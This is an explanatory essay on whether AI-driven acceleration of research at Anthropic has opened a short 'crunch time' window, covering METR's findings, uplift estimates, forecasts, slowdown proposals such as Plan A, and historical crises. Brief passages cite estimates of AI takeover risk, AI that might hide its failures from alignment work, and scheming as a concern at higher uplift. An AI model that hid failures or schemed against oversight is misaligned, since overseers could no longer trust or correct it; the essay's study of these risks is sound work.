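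The team also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check that last finding, because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. It also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures and forecasts, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power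 between capabilities and safety. Readers can dispute the benchmark estimate of 1.9 using public information, as dprkay's charts show, but they must largely trust METR on the 80 percent figure that makes the estimate relevant to crunch time.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a threshold of its own for this kind of acceleration. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, calls it "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarizes the version in force since July 2026, the threshold has two conditions:

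1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capability progress to go twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The cause is plausibly AI's automation of that research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's statements moved closer to the threshold during the year. In April it said the acceleration was well short of a sustained doubling due to AI. In August, according to Brinsa, its public report said the speed-up from AI was substantial but still less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in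 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's report a few days later and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

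Whether she is right depends partly on how one reads the conditions. METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow stretch for Anthropic, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If the fastest sustained pace was 10 percent above METR's baseline, the 1.9 falls to about 1.7. The share due to AI also matters. If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling, measured on a ratio scale, it contributed a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. That would meet a rule that requires a doubling with AI as the main cause, but not one that requires AI alone to have caused a full doubling.

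### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra calls the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, because she thinks a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger labour uplift.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which grows through more computation and better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit of progress per year, doubling the total means going from two units to four. Computation still contributes one, so algorithms must contribute three, progressing three times as fast as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, a 2.5-fold speed-up would be enough. Cotra estimates a speed-up of about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both its size and AI's share of it are uncertain.

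Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI hasn't multiplied that. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter about equally, so that research output grows with the square root of labour. Under that assumption, making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies offset the growing difficulty by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. To sustain a faster pace without buying chips faster, they need the uplift from AI to keep rising. Cotra guesses that it may need to be about 10 after several months of accelerated progress, though she stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

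Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. That is a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten would usually bring, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done in an hour as one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift in a similar way. With that uplift, the company would be indifferent between having its AI and having technical staff who, without AI, did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

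Anthropic's staff report figures in the same range. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra thinks this fits her estimate surprisingly well, but METR treated it as very loose evidence. There is good reason for caution, since METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and poorly framed questions. Software developers in METR's randomised trial also thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

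An estimate based on code output rather than self-reported speed is lower. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers spend half their time coding and the other half hasn't sped up, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or people may ask it for tools they wouldn't otherwise have built. Kwa's final estimate was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

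Kwa also estimated that doubling research progress would take an uplift of about 3.5. This is close to the low end of Cotra's range, probably because his formula leaves out her first step, in which algorithms must make up for computation that grows no faster than before. But going from 2.5 in the spring to 10 in October would mean a fourfold rise in about half a year. AI's help with work other than coding could account for some of that. Otherwise, labour explains less of the acceleration than Cotra's argument requires.

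### Why the extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year

Cotra expects the uplift to keep growing because better AI should speed up the researchers who build the next AI. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

A simplified calculation, using round numbers that are not hers, shows how a figure like that can arise. Suppose the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 over the past twelve months, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The next doubling takes six months, the one after it three, then a month and a half, and all the future doublings together fit into twelve months. Davidson and Houlden estimate that superintelligence is about ten years of ordinary progress beyond a superhuman coder. A company on this path would make that much progress shortly before the twelve months are over.

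| Time each doubling of the pace takes | Time to make ten years of earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | 12 months |
| 0.8 times as long | 22 months |
| Just as long | 26 months |
| No further doubling | 60 months |

Even the last row is fast by past standards, but it gives a government five years instead of one. METR's chart doesn't establish which row is right. The published fit is a straight line that got steeper in October 2025, and a straight line corresponds to the last row. But one year of noisy scores could hide a gentle curve, and the redacted forecasts might also be relevant.

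### The forecasts of November

Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two judgements, that there had been a doubling and that 80 percent of it was due to AI, and calculated that AI had caused a 1.7-fold acceleration. They reckon this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration that large by November.

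On 10 November, all of them forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Until then Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The update uses several methods:

| What the forecasters extrapolated | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
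|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste, in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| The growing uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far AI had automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift as staff report it, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

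Most of these methods ignore the further speed-up that automation would bring, so their forecasts could be too slow. The earliest date moved later when the forecasters also required the model to show only a 1.2-fold acceleration in May.

The dates agree fairly well, but they come from overlapping evidence. Nearly every row uses METR's estimate, Anthropic's scores or reports from Anthropic's staff, so if AI's share of the speed-up is half what METR guessed, most of the rows shift together. The February date is also weak because it comes from the few model runs that happened to match November's figure. The model's builders hadn't yet worked out why the other runs went wrong, and they described the analysis as highly preliminary.

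Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2018 for a gradual transition, gave similar estimates. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimated "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development did not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers moved at full speed without precautions. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to METR's finding and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

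His forecast still leaves a two-thirds chance that superintelligence won't arrive within the year. Others who took the report seriously also gave a wide range of possible dates. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and said he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought people should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had already been describing the same acceleration publicly. Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that transformative events might well happen within months rather than years.

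### Other explanations of the same chart

In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, offered an explanation for the faster progress that does not assume AI contributed to it. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI had caused a second speedup across the industry, one might expect the most advanced models to be improving at four times the original rate, but each company sped up only once. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

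Epoch AI's findings support part of this account. It found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, apparently caused by reasoning models. METR's view is also compatible with part of the account, since the team thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is about what kept the pace high a year later. METR thinks it was mostly AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

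Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) he explained why he had grown less comfortable with them. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but he thinks the separate computing power used for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. A company that gives its researchers twice as many chips for testing ideas can make faster progress even if its largest training runs grow no faster than before. If so, labour uplift could be well below Cotra's figure.

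He also argues that getting from a Superhuman AI Researcher to top-expert-dominating AI may require data from medicine, law or management that nobody can produce inside an AI company. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, so its report is not evidence that this later step will be quick. This is the strongest argument against inferring from the report that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, and it applies even if Cotra's uplift figure is right.

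Tom Davidson drew a similar line between two conclusions. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he made a strong update towards early full automation of AI research but only a moderate one towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. He divided the feedback loop into three stages:

- **More capable AI gives more research labour.** This link now looks much stronger to him, since a moderate rise in capability went with a large rise in labour.
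- **More labour gives more research effort.** A doubling without a serious shortage of chips counts against economists who expected bottlenecks to bite at once. Davidson always thought later bottlenecks more plausible, and the report hardly touches those.
- **More effort gives more capable AI.** Some of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, so returns to effort were a little better than he had believed.

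The stages are linked, so someone who doubts that AI labour caused the speed-up has to find another explanation for the faster progress, and may have to conclude that research effort produces more progress than expected. Davidson added in a later version that he was taking METR's report at face value.

### What the tests of public models add

METR published a second set of results on 20 November. The post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new test suite contains tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and more tasks without a clear right answer.

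The models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement on which models did much worse. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

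These findings fit the evidence from inside Anthropic, where AI sped up researchers without replacing them. Designing a useful evaluation is a small research project, and a company whose AI can't do that would struggle if its human scientists left. But the tests covered only public models, and stronger internal models might do better.

The main measure for such tests is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it for 26 models and 228 tasks without assuming that every tenfold increase in length adds the same difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early growth in time horizons came from models crossing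 this range. The best models were well past it by 2026, so the correction gives little reason to discount their recent gains.

### Which windows have opened

METR's figures allow a rough check of whether AI has reached the point where Cotra says crunch time starts. If AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, the company would keep about 59 percent of its current pace without AI. AI working alone would have to sustain more than that to reach parity, and more than 75 percent to pass Cotra's test for almost full automation. AI that can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training is very unlikely to do either.

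The Automated Coder is harder to rule out. Kwa observes that people now write very little code by hand, and a company might well prefer losing its software engineers to going back to writing code by hand. But no company has made that choice, and engineers also review code and decide what to build. It is too early to say firmly whether the window has opened under definitions that refer to influence or to the amount of safety work, because those windows depend on events that haven't happened.

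| Definition | Start mark | Passed by early December 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LessWrong forecaster's wider window | Investors and governments wake up; AI can do 20 percent of AI research tasks | Probably | AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development in August; investment is surging, but the definition sets no test for public awareness |
| Davidson's transition | AI can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks | Unknown | Tests measure the length and difficulty of tasks, not AI's share of the economy's work |
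| AI Futures Project, early mark | Automated Coder | Possibly | AI writes most code at leading companies; no company has tested the choice |
| Cotra's window | AI almost fully automates research at the leading company | No | METR found that AI can't yet contribute highly significant work on its own to the most important parts of training |
| AI Futures Project, later mark | Superhuman AI Researcher | No | Lifland and colleagues expect it in 2027 |
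| Davidson and Houlden's explosion | 30 AI systems per researcher, each at 30 times human speed | No | Cotra infers algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast; they expect about 8 times at their start mark |
| Stein-Perlman's period | Shortly before companies deploy critical models | Unknown | Only the date of deployment can settle it |
| Hadshar's period | Important decisions that people can influence become concentrated | Plausibly, for some people | Anthropic has to decide whether it has met its own threshold; other people's decisions may come later |
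| Kokotajlo's crucial period | No fixed start; it leads up to the first major potential point of no return | Plausibly | Mowshowitz considers a point of no return in 2027 realistic but unlikely |
| Tyre's final crunch time | The last stretch, in which most safety work gets done | Unknown | Nobody can know the total amount of work in advance |
| Carlsmith's sweet spot | AI can radically improve safety work but can't disempower people | Partly | Claude did well on alignment tasks with scores; METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful |
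| Period of the highest safety tax | Mild superintelligence | No | Public models still fall short of people on tests of judgement |
| Yudkowsky's jump | Self-improvement that sustains itself | No sign of it | Progress at Anthropic is faster, but people still direct the research |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's view | None, since they expect no critical point | Does not apply | They would reconsider if AI built better successors to itself |
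| Anthropic's "dramatically accelerated progress" (a company threshold, not a definition of crunch time) | Progress twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI | Disputed | Cotra says yes; Anthropic says it may do so imminently; METR's estimates fall on both sides of two |

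## How far the length of the window can be chosen

Like most estimates, Cotra's twelve months and the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A company that stopped training stronger models for three months would add three months to the window, provided no rival overtook it in the meantime. The time people can add therefore depends on how many developers slow down together.

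### A lead as a budget of time

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls it "burning a lead" when a company that is ahead slows down alone. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend at most about six months this way before the rival catches up.

The leading company may not want to use its whole lead for a pause. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a guide to a draft plan for a careful company in first place, assumes a lead of one to twelve months. Under the plan, the company pauses when AI becomes capable enough to manage AI research and safety work by itself, and spends most of the lead making that AI trustworthy. It saves the rest because the AI will then need time to align its own successors while rivals keep racing. A company with a six-month lead might pause for four months and save two. If the leading companies are only about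 a month apart, as Cotra guessed, the one in front will have very little time to pause.

Theft shortens the lead further. If the leader finished a model two months ago and a rival steals its weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the six-month lead falls to about two months. Stealing methods shortens the lead less, because the rival still has to train a model with them.

But theft can also make it easier for the leader to slow down without losing its lead. A rival that advances mainly by copying slows down whenever the leader does, and the draft plan treats an early slowdown in that case as having basically no downside. In an interview for 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo applies this reasoning to countries. He thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so the United States could regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match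 the rules. The argument fails if China can keep up the pace without copying.

A company could also keep developing AI slowly after losing its lead, and give its safety research to whoever overtook it. Carlsmith notes that the companies still racing would pose the same danger as before. According to the draft plan, chief executives are unlikely to allow this approach.

### Slowing by degrees

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that companies could put any share of their AI labour into capability research. The default is nearly all of it, and putting in none would be a full pause. If there were a clear warning that the one-year transition was about to start, she would vote to make it last ten years or more. She would rather have capabilities increase gradually over that time than stop for ten years and then increase suddenly, so that people could try out their safety methods on each slightly stronger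 system.

Suppose a takeoff lasts 12 months when companies put all their AI labour into capability research. If the pace depended on labour alone, halving that labour would double the window to 24 months. If chips for experiments matter equally, the pace varies with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's uplift estimate. Half the labour then gives 71 percent of the pace, and the window lasts 17 months. In general, if a share s of the labour stays on capability research,

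T = 12 / √s months.

| Share of AI labour on capability research | Window if only labour matters | Window if chips matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 12 months | 12 months |
| 50 percent | 24 months | 17 months |
| 25 percent | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10 percent | 10 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 percent | 100 years | 10 years |

These ratios hold even if AI progress speeds up further AI progress, as long as the supply of chips stays the same. With half the labour, the company moves at 71 percent of its former pace at every level of AI ability, so every stage takes 1.4 times as long. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a footnote to its definition of the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which says that doubling the inputs to research needn't double the rate of progress.

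To stretch the window tenfold, the company in the last column would have to move 99 percent of its AI labour to other work, or cut both the labour and the experimental chips to 10 percent. Kokotajlo suggests restricting both with a rule that companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and development. AI researchers run on chips too, so a company that had been using 60 percent of its computing power for research would have to cut its AI labour and its experiments to a third, which would stretch the 12 months in the example to three years.

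Such a rule avoids having to define safety research, a difficulty that made Cotra doubt that regulators could enforce a minimum safety share. But it also confines safety research to the same 20 percent. If lawmakers exempted safety work from the limit, inspectors would again have to decide which projects qualified.

### Time now and time later

In *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman concludes that slowing AI today mostly doesn't use up opportunities to slow it when the need is greater. A policy that slows dangerous AI now would make similar policies more likely later. But campaigners have limited time and may have to choose between slowing AI now and preparing to slow it later, and a company that gives up its lead by slowing down now can't use that lead to slow down later.

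Policies also differ in how they affect the leading companies' advantage. A temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations would hold back the leaders while the others caught up. A higher price for computing power would slow everyone about equally, and limits on the spread of ideas would mainly slow the followers. Stein-Perlman advises anyone who slows AI now to preserve the leaders' advantage, so that they can still slow down near the end.

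The main reason to save a pause for later is that AI will be able to do more with the time. A four-month pause yields eight months of work at the old pace if AI doubles the speed of safety research, and 40 months if AI makes it ten times as fast. *Planning for extreme AI risks* accordingly advises a hypothetical careful developer to scale up aggressively until AI has made software research more than three times as fast, and only then to turn to options such as a long coordinated pause.

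The drawback of that advice is that a developer that scales aggressively also brings the window forward, and then has to do its safety work with more dangerous AI. Under the draft plan for a careful leader, the developer accepts some risk of losing control while scaling up, in exchange for more time at the level where AI can help most. In the plan, AI is expected to become very useful for safety, and scheming by AI to become a serious concern, at a labour uplift of about threefold. Anthropic passed that point some time ago by Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift, but had not quite reached it in the spring by Kwa's estimate of 2.5.

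Waiting can also make a later race faster, because the stock of chips keeps growing. Kokotajlo thinks that if countries agreed to hold back and the agreement then collapsed, they might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. In the example above, ten times as many chips for both AI labour and experiments would cut the 12-month window to about five weeks.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. The scenario is explicitly a recommendation for what governments should do, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, in Axios' *First look* (2026), describes the aim as spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

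Kokotajlo summarizes the plan in four principles. Governments forbid intelligence explosions, so that AI improves at a regular pace every year. Companies publish how they train their models. AI spreads widely, so that no company or country has a monopoly. Finally, the deal has to be reversible. If it breaks down, the parties destroy the data centres built under it, so the race would resume with roughly the old stock of chips.

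Scott Alexander explains how the plan would be enforced in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which comes from a handful of factories. They then trace existing chips through customer records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. The forecasters estimate that this search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Both countries move their chips to licensed data centres, where each can inspect the other's. A government that hid the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them.

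In the mid-2030s the countries pause at top-expert-dominating AI. They keep it in secured data centres and put huge numbers of copies to work on alignment. The step from there to superintelligence takes about five years, compared with months in *AI 2027*, and the plan allows the pause to continue until alignment is solved.

Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough, partly because AI might hide its failures. Developers will probably also have to stop several times, reassess, and sometimes repeat a training run with a different design. He thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough with only human researchers, but a few years might be with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed.

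Taking fifty years would also carry risks. Alexander mainly worries that the deal would collapse. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, though the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware small enough to hide.

Life would still change quickly under Plan A. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The deal limits this growth by holding robots and computing power to a fourfold increase each year, and a critic in *Plan A by AI 2040* expects these limits to be the hardest part to negotiate. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent.

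### Anthropic's call for a coordinated slowdown

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. In the current policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful will set the pace. It therefore promises some measures only when it is confident that other relevant developers are taking them too.

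Anthropic says a credible pause would require well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with a way for each to check on the others and rules about what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. It warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build.

Plan A's inspectors would look first for chips, which are harder to hide than training runs. They would still need equipment to tell what the chips were doing. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that the equipment would take one or two years to develop, so it might be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If the November forecasts are right, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive before it does.

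Anthropic's call met with suspicion. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thinks Anthropic's chief executive wants to keep going at full speed. The call came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted. A conditional promise commits Anthropic to little until others accept the conditions, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do. But Anthropic's motives don't affect whether a verified slowdown would work.

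The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) rejects the premise that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous AI. If the group is right, a slowdown would delay useful technology to prevent something that wasn't going to happen.

### Rivals and delayed benefits

Giansiracusa also gave a slowdown "zero chance", naming Elon Musk as someone who would never agree to one. People who share this view often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the race may be easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma.

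In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if its rival does. If the rival races, you have a reason to race too. But if both countries go slowly, the risk falls to 10 percent. Racing ahead would then add 40 percentage points to your risk of dying, which may well outweigh the benefits of winning. Each side therefore wants to do whatever the other does, so its choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do.

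The example works only if both sides believe in the danger. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will race regardless, and Carlsmith accepts that this could make the real situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma. Within one country, a law can bind a company whose leader disagrees. No authority can bind countries in this way, and Carlsmith worries that creating one could concentrate too much power. He also warns that a badly designed slowdown might give authoritarian governments an advantage.

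AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* responds to the general objection that slowing AI is infeasible. It argues that researchers put enormous effort into technical alignment despite its enormous difficulty, but tend to dismiss slowing AI as soon as they see that it would be hard. This is a good reason to investigate slowing AI, though it doesn't show that any particular agreement would hold.

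Delay also harms people, because some will die of diseases that faster AI might have cured, and the world stays exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics for longer. Alexander accepts this as a reason to limit any delay to decades at most. He replies that Plan A would still use expert-level AI for medicine during the pause, and imagines cancer cures by 2035. His answer depends on people being able to control expert-level AI, and it doesn't help if a slowdown has to begin well below that level.

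### What governments can do in a month

Existing government procedures are closer in length to a company's lead than to Plan A's decade. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to an October article in Lawfare. If AI progress were twelve times faster than it used to be, those 30 days would bring about a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

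Giving officials access to a model before its release doesn't necessarily lengthen the window, because the company can use the model internally and train the next one while they test it. Four such reviews in a year could delay products by up to four months in total without slowing research. The window would grow by those months only if the company also stopped improving its AI during each review.

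Governments can act faster with powers they already have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. That order concerned access to finished models. Officials could order a company to stop training just as quickly, but they would need inspectors inside the data centres to know whether it had obeyed.

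## What past crises of days to months suggest about short windows

Past emergencies give some evidence of how much governments, companies and scientists can decide and build in a short time, and of how long they take to notice that a crisis has begun. Four are well documented: the diplomatic crisis of July 1914, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the weeks between the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 and the American bank rescue law, and the development of a Covid-19 vaccine in 2020. They lasted between 13 days and about 11 months. They can't show how long crunch time will last, because they were chosen for being short.

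### How long it took to notice

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Britain declared war on Germany 37 days later, but most governments had far less time to react. According to historian Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, published by 1914-1918-online, Germany promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support on 5 July. Two days later, ministers in Vienna agreed to provoke a war with Serbia by sending an ultimatum it would almost certainly refuse. They kept the plan secret, and leading figures in both countries went on holiday to make everything look normal.

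Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July 1914, just after the French president left Russia by ship, which made it hard for him to agree on a response with his Russian allies. Britain, France and Russia had expected some reaction to the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, but the harshness of the ultimatum surprised them. All three were at war 12 days later.

Investors had a strong financial reason to foresee the war, but they missed it too. In *Earning from History?*, Ferguson (2008) writes that the first English-language report he could find that the crisis might have financial consequences appeared on 22 July, on page 19 of *The Times*. On 24 July, the day after the ultimatum, British government bonds yielded 3.33 percent, slightly less than in early June. A week later the London Stock Exchange closed for five months.

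In 1962 American officials at first missed the Soviet missiles in Cuba because they had cut back the flights that would have found them. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, explains that U-2 spy planes normally crossed the island twice a month. On 29 August one of them photographed anti-aircraft missiles of a type that had already brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, feared an international uproar if Cuba shot down a U-2. On 10 September he persuaded other officials to replace a long flight over the island with four short ones, which stayed offshore or crossed only small parts of central and eastern Cuba. Bad weather then delayed the flights, because the CIA cancelled them if it expected clouds over more than a quarter of the sky.

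Recognisable missile equipment reached western Cuba on 17 or 18 September. Analysts found it four weeks later, on 15 October. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected since August that the Soviet Union would send such missiles, but most experts thought it wouldn't take the risk. The National Archives' *Cuban Missile Crisis* gives the usual dates for the crisis, from 16 October, when President Kennedy heard the news, to 28 October. Those thirteen days leave out the delay before the discovery, which was about twice as long.

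Officials had a reason to avoid flights over Cuba. In October a CIA expert put the chance of losing a plane on such a flight at one in six, and the resulting scandal was easier to imagine than what they might miss by not flying. AI companies face a similar choice about whether to let in outside investigators, whose findings could reveal a danger but could also help competitors.

In 2008 the US Treasury saw a danger but lacked the power to act. Credit markets had been in trouble since August 2007. In March and April 2008, Phillip Swagel, then the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy, and a colleague drafted a "break-the-glass" memo on ways to rescue the banking system in another emergency (Swagel 2009, *The Financial Crisis*). The Treasury saw no hope of getting the necessary law passed until its leaders could tell Congress that the crisis was "at the doorstep", when it might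 already be too late. They told Congress this on 18 September, three days after Lehman failed.

Vaccine developers noticed Covid-19 much sooner than most governments. The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan in December 2019, and Chinese researchers published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. According to *mRNA technology as one of the promising platforms for the SARS-CoV-2 vaccine*, many research organisations and companies then began work on a vaccine. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January and first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March.

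| Crisis and observer | Start, in hindsight | Recognition | Delay | Time from recognition to the end mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1914, British government | 28 June | 23 July | 25 days | 12 days, to Britain's declaration of war |
| Cuba, American government | 17–18 September 1962 | 15 October | 4 weeks | 13 days, to the Soviet announcement of withdrawal |
| US banks, leaders of Congress | August 2007 | 18 September 2008 | 13 months | 15 days, to the rescue law |
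| Covid-19, vaccine developers | December 2019 | 11 January 2020 | About a month | About 11 months, to the first US authorisations |

The start dates of these crises are open to dispute, as is that of crunch time. If the banking crisis began with Lehman's failure, the delay in telling Congress was three days rather than thirteen months. People also had good reasons to expect earlier alarms to pass. The great powers had settled several crises by negotiation in the years before 1914, and the London bond market had hardly reacted to them. An investor who sold everything at each alarm would have lost money until July 1914.

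If Anthropic's recent acceleration was the start of a decisive period, outsiders received METR's measurement of it about a year late. The British government in 1914 and the American government in 1962 faced shorter delays, although the AI companies' own statements had given outsiders earlier clues.

### What governments decided in days

In the Cuban missile crisis, both governments made their main decisions within two weeks. According to Dickinson College's timeline, Kennedy heard about the missiles on 16 October and on 22 October announced a "quarantine", a naval blockade to keep further weapons out of Cuba. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the White House and the Kremlin handled the crisis with relatively little input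 from the bureaucracies usually involved.

In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials could spend six days choosing a response because they believed no missile was ready to fire. Holland estimates that if they had found the missiles a week to ten days later, they would have judged some of them ready as soon as they found them. He thinks Kennedy might then have had to accept worse terms. Nobody can verify this, but the example shows how recognizing a threat late can change which options remain and how much time there is to choose.

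Legislatures can also act quickly. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion on 20 September 2008. The House of Representatives rejected the resulting bill on 29 September, and share prices fell almost 9 percent that day. Congress passed an amended version on 3 October, 13 days after the request. Earlier that summer, Congress had taken 17 days to pass a law letting the Treasury support the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If lawmakers were frightened enough, an AI bill might therefore take far less than the 18 months in the earlier examples.

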